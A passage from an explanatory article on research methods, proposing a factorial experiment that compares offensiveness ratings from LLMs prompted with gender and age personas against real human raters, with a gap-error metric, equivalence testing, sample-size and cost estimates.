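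These are good reasons to report results for broad groups, but weaker ones to collect only broad answers. A researcher can group exact ages later but can't recover them from the groups. Privacy is the exception, because people's details are safest if nobody collects them. A reasonable compromise is to analyze exact ages under restricted access and publish only the age groups.

### A better experiment

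A study of offensiveness ratings could use 200 comments and the following personas:

- **Gender:** woman, man, non-binary person, or no gender stated.
- **Age:** every fourth year from 18 to 78, or no age stated.
- **Placebo:** a house number from 18 to 78, in the same steps as the ages.
- **Wording:** four versions of each prompt, such as a direct instruction, an interview, a list of traits, and a question about how such a person would answer.

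Four gender options and seventeen age options make 68 combinations, including a baseline that states neither trait. With four wordings, 200 comments and three runs of each prompt, the study needs 163,200 answers from each model, plus 38,400 for the placebo personas. This is feasible, since Weeber and colleagues collected about 1.5 million answers per model. The wording about how someone else would answer also needs a baseline about "a person", so that the effect of changing the question isn't mistaken for an effect of gender or age. A smaller test could compare "Sex: female" with "Gender: woman".

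Because every gender appears with every age, the analysis can test for interactions, such as an age effect that is stronger for women. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues left such combinations for future work, although the EXIST labels would have allowed them to study these. Fitting a curve to the ratings across the sixteen ages would reveal any peak or late rise, and comparing it with the curve for house numbers would show how much of the pattern comes from the number itself.

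The human ratings have to come from people who give their exact age, answer both of the National Academies' questions and rate the comments for themselves. The main result is the difference between two gaps:

gap error = (model as a woman − model as a man) − (women − men)

A gap error of zero means the model reproduces the real gender difference, even if all its ratings are too high. The same calculation works for non-binary people and men, or for two ages. The researchers should also score each persona against the other groups' ratings.

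Concluding that a gap error is negligible requires an equivalence test with a limit chosen in advance. On a scale from 1 to 5, a limit of 0.1 points would be strict enough to catch the invented gender gap of about 0.17 points that Occhipinti and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models.

That limit determines how many people to recruit. Suppose people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With 150 women and 150 men, the standard error of the human gap is 0.5 × √(2/150) ≈ 0.06, so the 95% interval extends about 0.11 points each way, too wide to fit within the limit even if the model were perfect. With 800 of each, it extends 0.05 points. With 800 men and 200 non-binary people, it extends 0.08 points, which fits only if the estimated error is close to zero.

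Collecting ratings from people would cost much more than collecting them from the model. At the $12 an hour that Wang and colleagues paid, half an hour each from 1,800 participants would cost $10,800 before fees. Schäfer and colleagues paid $54 for all their GPT-4o ratings.
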